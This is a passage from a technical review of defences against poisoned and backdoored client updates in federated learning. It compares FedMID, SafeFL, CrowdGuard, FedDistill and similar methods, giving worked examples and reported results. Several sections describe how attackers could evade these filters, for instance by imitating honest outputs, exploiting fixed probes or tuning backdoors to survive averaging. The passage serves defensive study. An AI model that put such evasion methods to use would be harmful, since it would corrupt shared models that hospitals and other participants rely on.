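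FedREDefense can also miss attackers who train normally on poisoned data, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. These attackers produce genuine training updates, which the server can reproduce. When the 28 attackers shifted every label to the next class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.7% without an attack to 53.0%. It fell to 47.0% when they also enlarged their updates as far as the test allowed. This loss is substantial, though Xie and colleagues consider it tolerable compared with the damage from other attacks.

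Output comparison works well as a complement here because a model that has learned wrong labels gives different predictions on many inputs. In Dou and colleagues' tests, SafeFL-CL classified every client correctly under a label-flipping attack on CIFAR-10.

### When the inputs come from poisoned models

If a server builds its test inputs from clients' models, attackers may be able to influence those inputs. In the one-parameter example, suppose attackers had moved the early global models from 0 to −1 and then to −1.5. The server's artificial example would then be (1, −2). An honest client that sent *w* = 1.9 would have a loss of 7.6, while an attacker that sent −1.9 would have a loss of 0.005, so the server would reject the honest client and keep the attacker.

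GAN-Filter shows that this can happen in practice. On evenly split MNIST, it reached 94.5% accuracy when one of ten clients flipped the sign of its updates, but only 9.6%, no better than guessing, when that client used MPAF. Wang and colleagues explain that MPAF corrupts the global model over many rounds, and the corrupted model then guides the generator. GAN-Filter also did particularly badly when attacks began in the first round, before the generator had a sound global model to learn from. These results come from the designers of a competing method, but the explanation fits how GAN-Filter works.

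SafeFL tries to keep attackers out of the models it stores. In each of the first 25 or 30 rounds, before it has any artificial examples, the server groups the clients' parameters with *k*-means and averages only the largest group. Because this step relies on parameter distance, attackers who stay close to the honest clients could remain in the largest group, and with uneven data the group might exclude many honest clients. SafeFL builds its examples only once, so any contamination would affect all later rounds.

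Dou and colleagues did not measure how many attackers got through this first filter, but one of their experiments shows how much SafeFL-CL's accuracy depends on it. When they replaced *k*-means with mean shift in the early rounds and left the rest of the method unchanged, the share of clients classified correctly fell from 100% to 79% under Trim and from 100% to 72% under DBA. Because 30% of the clients were attackers, accepting every client would have classified 70% correctly, which is only slightly worse than the DBA result.

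FedFG builds new probes in every round, so one bad round doesn't necessarily affect later ones. But it averages all the clients' generators before it rejects any clients. It weights each generator by its client's accuracy in the previous round, which reduces the influence of clients that have already performed badly but doesn't protect against an attacker who has behaved well until then. In the main tests, the attackers were honest for 20 rounds, so they had normal weights when they began attacking. If three of ten equally weighted clients then reverse an update that would otherwise match the honest ones, the averaged generator moves only 40% as far as it should. An attacker could do more harm by sending a generator with greatly enlarged parameters.

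FedFG nevertheless withstood MPAF, in which attackers enlarge their updates. This may be because even a damaged generator gives every client the same inputs, so the server can still compare their predictions. When attacks began in the first round, FedFG failed in one of the settings tested, where 30% of clients used sign-flipping attacks on unevenly split MNIST.

FedMID's noise does not have this problem, because attackers cannot influence how the server draws it. FLTrust also avoids it, because the server's operator collects real data. Neither Dou and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared their methods with FedMID, or replaced their synthetic inputs with noise while keeping everything else the same. It is therefore unclear how much a server gains by using more realistic inputs and accepting the risk that attackers will shape them.

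## Attackers who imitate honest outputs, and honest clients who look unusual

Two models can agree on every probe and still differ on other inputs. Suppose each client's model takes a single number *x*. Client A's computes relu(x), and client B's computes

$$\mathrm{relu}(x)+5\,\mathrm{relu}(x-6)$$

A and B give the same output for every *x* up to 6, but at *x* = 10, A gives 10 and B gives 30. If the server draws its probes from the standard normal distribution, about one in a billion will exceed 6. With 100 probes in each of 100 rounds, the server has about one chance in 100,000 of seeing any difference. Reading the hidden layer would not help, because B's second hidden unit outputs zero on every probe up to 6, and an honest network may well have a unit that does the same.

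An ideal backdoor changes the model's outputs only on inputs that carry the trigger, so a server without the trigger can't detect it by comparing outputs. Real backdoors are detectable only because planting them has side effects. A network uses the same weights for triggered and ordinary images, so training it on triggered images usually changes its outputs on ordinary ones slightly. The attacker controls this training and can therefore influence the size of the change.

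Untargeted attacks are easier to detect in principle, since they have to change outputs on ordinary inputs to do harm. A server could detect the damage directly by testing models on a few real photographs. Testing on noise is less reliable, because a network can easily distinguish noise from photographs, and an attacker could train a model that behaves normally on noise and badly on photographs.

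### The attacker's dilemma

DeepSight (Rieger et al.) argues that an attacker must choose between a strongly trained backdoor, which leaves traces the server can detect, and a weakly trained one, which may pass the filter but is diluted when averaged with honest updates. Clipping stops the attacker from making up for this dilution with a larger update.

A rough calculation shows how dilution works. Suppose the backdoor succeeds once the global model's score for the attacker's class on triggered images has risen by 5. In each round the attackers add *a* to this score, after averaging, and honest training removes a fraction *r* of what has built up. After *t* rounds the score has risen by

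$$b_t=\frac{a}{r}\Big(1-(1-r)^t\Big)$$

which can never exceed *a*/*r*. If one of ten clients is malicious and its own model raises the score by 5 each time, *a* is 0.5. With *r* = 0.2 the total stays below 2.5 and the backdoor fails. With *r* = 0.05 it passes 5 in round 14. With four attackers *a* is 2, and even at *r* = 0.2 the backdoor succeeds in the fourth round. Scores in a real network don't add up so neatly, but the dependence on these two quantities is plausible.

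The dilemma therefore holds when attackers are few and honest training quickly erases what they add. It is weaker for a trigger that honest clients rarely have in their data, such as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' racing stripe, since little in honest training would correct the model's response to it. The dilemma also depends on clipping, because an attacker who could enlarge an update tenfold would raise *a* from 0.5 to 5 and succeed at once. FedMID gives suspicious clients less weight but does not clip updates, and SafeFL averages the models it accepts, so both must detect an enlarged update to stop it.

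The defence works only if the server can detect every backdoor strong enough to survive averaging, and nothing guarantees that it can. In DeepSight's CIFAR-10 test, the filter let a backdoor through but clipping apparently stopped it, as intended. But in Ye and colleagues' tests, lightly poisoned data produced a backdoor that was too weak for FoolsGold to detect and still strong enough to work.

### Tests against informed attackers

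Han and colleagues tested FedMID against attackers who know the defence and train their models to give hidden outputs similar to the global model's. These are the accuracies under untargeted attacks, with an undefended server for comparison:

| Dataset | FedAvg, simple attack | FedMID, simple attack | FedMID, imitating attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.8% | 74.8% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.2% |
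| SVHN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 33.0% | 36.7% | 34.4% |

Imitation caused no loss on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, so Han and colleagues' description of the loss as minimal is fair for those datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, FedMID lost 4.3 points when attackers imitated honest outputs. Against the simple attack, FedAvg scored 7 points lower than FedMID, so by that measure imitation cancelled about three fifths of FedMID's benefit. The proportion was about the same on TinyImageNet.

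Against backdoors, they report that FedMID did somewhat worse than before but kept attack success below that of RFA, the geometric-median defence. That is easy to achieve on CIFAR-10, where the simple attack succeeded 44.8% of the time against RFA, but much harder on CIFAR-100, where it succeeded only 0.7% of the time.

The test was also mild. Han and colleagues trained the attackers both to do harm and to imitate the global model, but added the two goals together without trying different balances between them. The most dangerous attacker is somewhere in between, because one trained only to do harm is easy to detect and one trained only to imitate is harmless. A single untuned setting is unlikely to have found that balance. The unchanged results on CIFAR-100 and SVHN could mean that FedMID caught the attackers, or that the attackers mostly imitated the global model and hardly attacked. The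 paper does not report how many attackers received weight, which would show which explanation is correct.

The global model may also not be the best thing for an attacker to imitate. FedMID compares clients with one another after local training has moved each of them away from the global model. If honest clients have all moved in a similar direction, as they tend to early on, a model that stayed close to the global model may look unusual.

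Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL against an attacker who knows every honest client's model and the server's aggregation rule. SafeFL-CL, the version that clusters losses, classified between 94% and 97% of clients correctly on the five datasets. DeepSight classified only 72% to 81% correctly, and accepting every client would have scored 70%. On CIFAR-10, DeepSight missed 29% of the attackers and rejected 20% of the honest clients, after correcting for the paper's swapped labels on these two error rates. DeepSight's global model was 62% accurate, compared with 75% without an attack. The global model produced with the coordinate-wise median was 21% accurate.

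These are good results for SafeFL, but they probably don't show how well it would work against an attacker trying to evade it. The attack came from earlier work, so it wasn't designed with SafeFL's synthetic examples in mind. It was also untargeted, which makes DeepSight's poor results less surprising.

The attackers in the FLARE experiments had adapted to other defences and disguised only their parameters. None of these tests covers the hardest case, a backdoor attacker who imitates honest outputs and tunes the attack until it works.

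### Whether fresh, secret probes help

In Han and colleagues' pseudocode for FedMID, the server draws new noise images each time it combines the clients' updates, when attackers can no longer change their models. An attacker's model therefore has to imitate honest outputs on noise in general. If the server reused the same images in every round and an attacker got hold of them, the model would only have to do so on those images.

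Fresh probes also let the server draw a statistical conclusion. Suppose a poisoned model gives noticeably different outputs on a fraction *p* of all noise images. The chance that M independent probes all miss the difference is

$$(1-p)^M$$

With 100 probes, the chance that they all miss the difference is 0.6% if *p* is 5%, but 37% if *p* is 1%. Over 20 rounds the server draws 2,000 probes, and if a model keeps differing on 1% of noise, at least one probe will almost certainly reveal it.

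FedMID could miss a single unusual hidden output, because it averages over all pairs of probes and honest clients ordinarily differ from one another. A server could also check the largest disagreement on any single probe, though honest clients would sometimes disagree on one too.

The conclusion covers only inputs of the same kind as the probes, however many the server draws. For a trigger, *p* is effectively zero because noise almost never contains one, and drawing new noise does not change that. Mixing probe types, such as noise, smoothed noise and generated images, would force an attacker to imitate honest outputs on more kinds of input. This seems worth testing, but it would still miss a trigger that resembles none of the probes.

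SafeFL is more exposed because it never replaces its examples. It builds them from the early global models, which it also sends to the clients, so a patient attacker could probably produce similar examples without seeing the server's. Periodically rebuilding them from recent global models would help a little, but the server would have to repeat thousands of optimisation steps each time.

Attackers can also learn from the server's decisions. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets outsiders check the server's work without learning which clients it rejected, or how many. The system hides this information partly because attackers could use it to design updates that only just pass. The global model can still reveal some of it. If the server accepts an attacker's update as one of ten with equal weight,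 the next global model contains a tenth of that update, and an attacker who sent something distinctive may be able to recognise it.

### Honest clients with different answers

Relaxing the server's threshold to reject fewer honest clients lets more attackers through. Comparing outputs prevents some false alarms, such as those caused by reordered hidden units, but honest clients with different data also learn different functions, each of which may be correct.

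Suppose two hospitals train models to recognise skin cancer, and that in one of them half of the photographed moles are cancerous, while in the other only 5% are. Both models see the same ambiguous photograph, which is twice as likely to come from a cancerous mole as from a harmless one. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{cancer}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{cancer})}{P(x\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{cancer})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

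The odds are 2 to 1 (a probability of 67%) at the first hospital and 2 to 19 (just under 10%) at the second, and each answer is correct for that hospital's patients. The two models' log-odds differ by ln 19 ≈ 2.9 on every photograph. If this difference comes from the output layer's biases, it is the same on noise.

DeepSight's probability ratios would show this difference clearly, but FedMID's distance matrices would not, because adding a constant to the logits leaves them unchanged. Comparing logits class by class would expose attackers who exploit this insensitivity, but it would also make the second hospital look more suspicious. A server would have to allow for honest shifts of a few units and reject only much larger ones.

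In practice, uneven data also affect the hidden layers, because a client with few classes needs different features. The attack success rate against FedMID on CIFAR-10 nearly doubled when β fell from 0.5 to 0.25, which suggests that honest and malicious clients became harder to tell apart. FedMID always gives the most unusual client zero weight, so even without an attack, an honest hospital that was the most unusual in every round would never contribute directly to the global model.

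FedMID penalizes such a client most in rounds without an attacker. Suppose honest clients have anomaly scores between 1 and 1.5 in a network with one layer. Without an attacker, min-max scaling turns 1.5 into the worst possible score, and the client with that score gets no weight. If an attacker with a score of 5 joins the round, the same client's scaled anomaly falls to (1.5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.125, and the client gets full weight.

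Dou and colleagues measured false alarms by running several defences with no attackers. FEMNIST is the most informative of their datasets here because its clients differ naturally, with handwriting from different people. On this dataset, SafeFL-CL accepted all the honest clients, DeepSight 93%, FLTrust 89%, FLDetector 63%, and FLAME, which clusters clients by their parameters, 61%. These figures support the view that looking at outputs reduces false alarms, although DeepSight also uses parameters, and some of the paper's other detection figures cannot be right.

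Dou and colleagues also varied how uneven the CIFAR-10 data were, and SafeFL-CL's accuracy under three attacks stayed between 93% and 100%. It is unclear whether SafeFL-CL does better on even or uneven data. By the paper's definition, a setting of 0.1 means perfectly even data when there are ten classes, so SafeFL-CL would do slightly worse on even data. But they explain FLDetector's results by its trouble with very uneven data, and FLDetector's lowest scores are at 0.1 and 0.3. Either the table's scale runs opposite to the definition or the explanation is wrong.

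Test accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of error. A server could exclude a small hospital from every round and lose only a fraction of a point on a general test set, while the model remained bad at a disease that only this hospital treats. FedMAST repeatedly rejected the same honest clients, and this was also hard to see in its overall accuracy. Researchers should report how often a defence rejects each honest client and how accurate the final model is on that client's data.

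### SafeFL in an independent test

In September 2026, Lesaignoux and colleagues included SafeFL among the baselines for their own defence, which compares each client's parameters with the average by cosine similarity. They used six untargeted attacks, with 10% to 40% of clients malicious, and no backdoors. The last column below gives the accuracy lost with SafeFL, relative to FedAvg without an attack and averaged over all attacks and attacker shares:

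| Dataset | Network | Clients | Rounds | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | Convolutional | 30 or 50 | 30 | 45.3 points |
| Synthetic (tabular data) | Fully connected | 20 | 30 | 13.7 points |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | LSTM | 20 | 10 | 6.7 points |

(The paper gives both numbers of clients for FEMNIST.) On average over the three datasets, SafeFL lost 21.9 points, Krum lost 4.1, the coordinate-wise median lost 2.8, and Lesaignoux and colleagues' method lost 2.7.

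On Sentiment140, SafeFL classified fewer than 70% of clients correctly under most attacks when few clients were malicious. With two attackers among 20 clients, a server that accepted everyone would score 90%. A score below 70% means more than six mistakes. At most two of these can be missed attackers, so the server must have rejected more than four of the 18 honest clients. On the synthetic data, SafeFL scored below 30% against two of the attacks when 40% of clients were malicious, while random guessing would average 50%.

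A likely explanation is that SafeFL-CL keeps the largest cluster of losses, and an honest majority does not always form the largest cluster. In most of these attacks, the malicious clients all send the same update and therefore have exactly the same loss. Suppose six of 20 clients are malicious, and the 14 honest ones split into clusters of five, five and four because their data is uneven. The server would keep all six attackers and reject every honest client. This does not by itself explain why SafeFL did well on FEMNIST against STATOPT, in which the attackers also send a common update. But that update is much cruder, and the honest clients' losses may have looked alike by comparison.

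In the Mimic attack, the malicious clients all copy the update of one honest client, chosen for being unusual, so that its data count several times over. The copies give the same outputs as the original on every input, so no probe could distinguish them. The only clue is that several clients have sent the same model, which FoolsGold would penalize but FedMID would not.

The test was not entirely fair to SafeFL. Dou and colleagues trained for 1,000 to 2,000 rounds and collected the first 25 or 30 global models before building any synthetic examples. If the retest did the same on FEMNIST, SafeFL could have used its examples only in the last five rounds and would have filtered clients by their parameters until then. On Sentiment140, SafeFL's usual procedure could not have started, because it pairs global models that are 15 rounds apart and training ended after ten. The examples would also have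 needed to be adapted to text, because gradient descent cannot adjust words smoothly as it can pixels. Lesaignoux and colleagues do not say what settings they used.

Their results are therefore weak evidence of how SafeFL performs in long training runs with hundreds of clients. They are more relevant to a group of 20 organisations that plan to train for a few dozen rounds. Such a group would do better with the coordinate-wise median, at least against untargeted attacks.

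## What the server must see, and what the comparison costs

Synthetic inputs save the server from collecting data, but the server must still be able to run each client's model. FedMID first rebuilds each client's whole network from its update. Parameter methods such as Krum and the coordinate-wise median don't run the models, but they also need each update in readable form. Giving the server readable updates weakens the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide, because a trained model's parameters can reveal information about its training data.

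### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a group of cryptographic methods that let the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but no individual update. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose three clients' updates to one parameter are 2, 3 and 7. Clients 1 and 2 share the random number 40, clients 1 and 3 share 15, and clients 2 and 3 share 8. Client 1 sends 2 + 40 + 15 = 57, client 2 sends 3 − 40 + 8 = −29, and client 3 sends 7 − 15 − 8 = −16. The random numbers cancel in the sum, which is 12, the same as 2 + 3 + 7.

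Federated averaging needs only the sum of the clients' updates, but the sum gives the server only one model to probe. The server might notice that the average model behaves oddly, but it could not tell which client was responsible. As a compromise, it could sum the updates in small groups and compare the groups' average models. However, rejecting a group also rejects its honest members. With ten clients in five pairs and two attackers in different pairs, the server would discard two honest clients along with the attackers.

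### What probing reveals

A server can extract private information by probing, and DeepSight's probability ratios are designed to reveal which clients have a similar mix of labels. In the earlier example of two hospitals with different cancer rates, a server that knew the first hospital's rate could work out the second's from the models' responses to noise, as long as the difference lay in the output biases.

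A curious server could do this to any model it can read, whether or not it runs a defence. But a defence that compares outputs is a reason to let the server keep that access. FedFG limits the exposure by keeping each client's feature extractor private, but the server then can't inspect that part of the network.

Sending the server only hidden outputs on noise would not fully solve the problem either. Raikwar and Mishra trained student models on a teacher model's responses to noise, and the students classified photographs with 87% accuracy. A large enough set of responses is therefore almost as revealing as the model, though a hundred would reveal much less.

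### Letting clients examine one another's models

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) uses protected hardware to inspect the models without letting anyone read them. Many processors can run a program in a secure enclave, an area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. Another machine can check which program the enclave is running before sending it anything, through a procedure called attestation.

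Each client encrypts its trained model and sends it to an enclave on the server, which passes all the models to enclaves on the clients. Each client's enclave runs them on that client's data and measures how far each layer's outputs are from the global model's. It divides this distance by the corresponding distance for the client's own model, which is assumed to be honest, then subtracts one and squares the result, keeping the sign. A model 1.5 times as far from the global model as the client's own scores 0.25, and one three times as far scores 4.

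The enclave reduces the scores to one number per model and runs several statistical tests on them. If the tests show a significant irregularity, it divides the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and tests again. It then uses a vote to choose which models to accept.

Enclaves keep the models secret but cannot guarantee honest votes, because a malicious client can give its enclave false data. With a simple majority vote, nine attackers among 19 clients would need only one mistaken honest vote to get a poisoned model accepted. The server therefore groups similar ballots into two clusters, discards the smaller one, and adopts the most common ballot among the rest.

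In nearly all of Rieger and colleagues' tests, CrowdGuard caught every attacker and accepted every honest client, including with nine attackers among 20 clients and very uneven data. The exception was a first round with a randomly initialised model, in which CrowdGuard accepted everyone but the model did not learn the backdoor. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ye and colleagues, who found that CrowdGuard failed whenever clients had different mixes of classes.

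CrowdGuard also needs clients with hardware that supports enclaves, which is more realistic for hospitals than for phones. If only some clients have this hardware, they can vote on behalf of all clients, but most of the voters may then be malicious. Researchers have extracted data from enclaves through side channels, such as timing or memory use. Rieger and colleagues leave these attacks outside their scope.

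A method that uses synthetic inputs needs no client data, so it could run in a single enclave on the server. A CrowdGuard client took 29.5 seconds to check 20 models, including 19.7 seconds to run the models. With 2,560 images per client, and counting the global model, that is about 54,000 forward passes (runs of a network on one input). At the same speed, the 1,000 passes that FedMID needs for ten clients and 100 probes would take less than half a second, although FedMID's network may be larger. Using a single server enclave looks like the most practical way to combine output comparison with privacy, but Han and colleagues did not test it.

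### Proving that the server filtered honestly

Cryptography can also let outsiders check the server's work. In the system of Lesaignoux and colleagues, each client scales its update to length one and publishes a commitment to every parameter. A commitment hides a number but prevents the client from changing it later. For a number *m*, it is

$$c=mG+oH$$

where *o* is a random number, and G and H are public elements of a mathematical group in which recovering *m* from *c* is impractical. The sum of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of their numbers, so anyone can check additions without seeing the numbers themselves.

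The server adds up the scaled updates to get a reference vector *ū* and accepts client *i* if the cosine of the angle between its update *uᵢ* and *ū* is at least a threshold τ. Divisions and square roots are awkward to prove, so the server instead proves whether both of these inequalities hold:

$$\langle\bar u,u_i\rangle\ge0,\qquad \langle\bar u,u_i\rangle^2\ge\tau^2\|\bar u\|^2$$

It publishes zero-knowledge proofs for the cosines, the decisions and the final average. These proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the secret values behind it. At the scale Lesaignoux and colleagues studied, producing and checking them took minutes.

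This protects clients from a cheating server but not from a curious one, because the server still receives every update in readable form. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately leave that problem aside. Other researchers have hidden the updates from the server while it filters them, for example by computing cosine similarities on encrypted updates or combining Multi-Krum with secret sharing.

Comparing outputs in this way would be much harder. Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that even comparing two hidden numbers takes a relatively large amount of computation. Every ReLU compares a number with zero, and a common version of ResNet-18 for small images computes about 557,000 ReLUs per image, so 1,000 forward passes would need about 557 million comparisons. The cosine test needs only two comparisons per client, although the proof of the average needs further checks for each parameter.

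Clients could instead run the probes themselves and send only the outputs, with secure aggregation hiding their updates. But an attacker could then report outputs from an unpoisoned model while adding a poisoned update to the sum. To prevent this, each client would have to prove that its outputs came from the model it submitted, which requires the same computationally intensive proof of a forward pass.

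### The cost of the comparison

Without encryption, comparing outputs is fairly cheap. With N clients, M probes and L layers, the server makes N × M forward passes per round. Comparing every client's distance matrices with every other client's then takes about N²·L·M² operations. For ten clients, 100 probes and five layers, that is 1,000 forward passes and

$$10^2\times5\times100^2=5{,}000{,}000$$

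operations. Because the matrices are symmetric and the server needs to compare each pair of clients only once, about 1.1 million would be enough.

Building the distance matrices takes more computation than comparing them, because each distance covers all the values in a layer. If the five layers are the outputs of ResNet-18's four groups of blocks and the logits, they hold about 123,000 values per image. Computing the distances for ten clients, with 4,950 pairs of probes each, then takes about 6 billion operations. The forward passes take about 560 billion multiplications, so they account for nearly all of the arithmetic.

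Han and colleagues measured the time per round on CIFAR-10, relative to FedAvg:

| Method | Relative time |
|---|---|
| FedAvg, RFA | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 |
| FoolsGold, FLTrust | 1.04 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.06 |
| FedMID | 1.22 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.27 |
| FedCPA | 1.39 |
| ResidualBase | 1.99 |

FedMID's main results are identical to those listed for 500 probes, so Han and colleagues evidently used 500 by default, or 5,000 forward passes per round across the ten clients. The clients train on about 25,000 images per round, and training on an image takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes. Probing should therefore add about 7% to the computation, not 22%. The remaining time probably goes on handling the models and their outputs, and better code might reduce it. The median's figure is also surprisingly high, which suggests that these times depend a lot on the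 implementation. Using 100 probes, which worked equally well in the tests, would cut the forward passes to about 1% of the training computation.

These times come from a simulation that includes the clients' training. In a real system, the clients train simultaneously on their own devices, while the server does all the probing. The server also needs more memory, because it must keep every update until it has calculated FedMID's weights. With plain FedAvg, it can add each update to a running total and then delete it. For ResNet-18, storing the updates takes about 45 megabytes per client, or 45 gigabytes for a round with 1,000 clients.

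FedMID adds no work for the clients, whereas CrowdGuard's server has to send 20 models to each of 20 clients, and every client has to run them all.

### When clients send only predictions

Clients can also take part without sending their models. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) studies a system called FedDistill, in which clients train on their private data and then send their class probabilities for a public set of unlabelled images. The server averages these predictions, trains its own model to reproduce them and sends that model to the clients for the next round. In this system, the server can compare only the clients' outputs.

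This limits what attackers can do. Let α be the share of malicious clients, and let Ȳ_H and Ȳ_B be the average predictions of the honest and malicious clients for an image. The overall average Ȳ satisfies

$$\bar Y=(1-\alpha)\bar Y_H+\alpha\bar Y_B,\qquad \|\bar Y-\bar Y_H\|=\alpha\|\bar Y_B-\bar Y_H\|\le\sqrt2\,\alpha$$

because two sets of probabilities are never more than √2 apart. In FedAvg, by contrast, one attacker can move the average parameters as far as it likes.

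Roux and colleagues found that plain FedAvg collapsed when 10% of clients sent random noise as parameters. FedDistill lost only about three percentage points of accuracy when nine of 20 clients gave images random labels. FedAvg had no defence in this comparison, so the result does not show that FedDistill is safer than FedAvg with a robust aggregation rule such as the median.

A bounded attack can still be harmful. Suppose honest clients give three classes average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and nine of 20 clients are malicious. If all nine give the third class a probability of 1, its overall average becomes 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.56, and the server learns the wrong label.

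In the first of the paper's two new attacks, the attackers choose the class that is least likely for each image according to the honest clients' predictions. In the second, they choose the class least similar to the one the honest clients predict, for example "dog" for a ship. Both attacks assume that the attackers can see the honest predictions before sending their own, and the second also uses a pretrained model to measure similarity. The paper tests the attacks on CINIC-10, a set of small photographs, with nine attackers among 20 clients. Accuracy without an attack was 80.2%.

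| Attack | Plain average | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Least likely class | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| Least similar class | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

Cronus is an earlier defence that discards outlying predictions for each image separately. ExpGuard, which Roux and colleagues propose, instead gives each client an outlier score σᵢ based on all of its predictions and updates the client's weight *pᵢ* in every round:

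$$p_i^{t+1}=p_i^t\,e^{-\sigma_i}$$

Suspicion therefore accumulates over rounds, so a client that scores 1 higher than the others in three successive rounds ends up with only about 5% as much weight as they have. The best version of ExpGuard measures outliers along the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most, because attackers who push the average the same way increase the variation in that direction.

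Attackers can get around this by sending, for each image, whichever honest client's prediction would do the most damage. This reduced ExpGuard's accuracy to about 73% on CINIC-10. On CIFAR-100, it fell to between 46% and 49%, compared with 66.8% without an attack. Plain averaging did slightly better than ExpGuard against these disguised attacks, but much worse against undisguised ones.

Roux and colleagues tested only evenly distributed data, so it is unclear how often ExpGuard would penalise honest clients with unusual data. They also measured only the loss of accuracy, not backdoors. FedDistill may resist backdoors better, because a backdoored model that gives normal predictions on the public images passes little of the backdoor to the server's model. But this protection is not certain, since researchers have designed backdoors to survive distillation.

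A suitable public dataset can be hard to find. For CIFAR-100, Roux and colleagues tried two other image collections as the public set, but accuracy was poor, so they used the clients' own training images instead. Predictions on realistic images can also reveal the mix of labels in a client's data, even though the server no longer sees the model.

Comparing predictions takes 0.08 seconds per round for 100,000 images in ten classes. Training the server's model takes far more computation. In the CINIC-10 tests, the server started from scratch in every round and trained for up to 80 passes over 90,000 images, or up to 7.2 million images counting repeats. FedMID's probing needs only a small fraction of that computation.

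### Distillation when clients still send models

FedDistill is resilient because it restricts what clients send, not because it uses distillation. In *HYDRA-FL*, Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024) found that distillation techniques meant to help with uneven data can make poisoned models reduce accuracy more.

*Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues, 2025) therefore filters the models before distilling them. The server calculates the cosine similarity between each client's parameters and the global model's, clusters these values and keeps the cluster with the highest average similarity. It then takes the coordinate-wise median of the remaining models and drops any that are unusually far from it. Finally, it averages the models that are left and trains the result to match their combined predictions on unlabelled data. The server looks for attackers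 by comparing parameters and uses outputs only to build the global model.

Alharbi and colleagues tested this method against five backdoor attacks, with up to 60% of clients malicious, and report accuracy above 80% and attack success below 17%. It can work without an honest majority because it keeps the cluster most similar to the global model, not the largest one. But an attacker who changes the global model only slightly will remain very similar to it, and could pass this first filter more easily than an honest client with unusual data. The server must also be able to read the clients' models and must hold real data. In the experiments, its unlabelled set was 16% of the training data.
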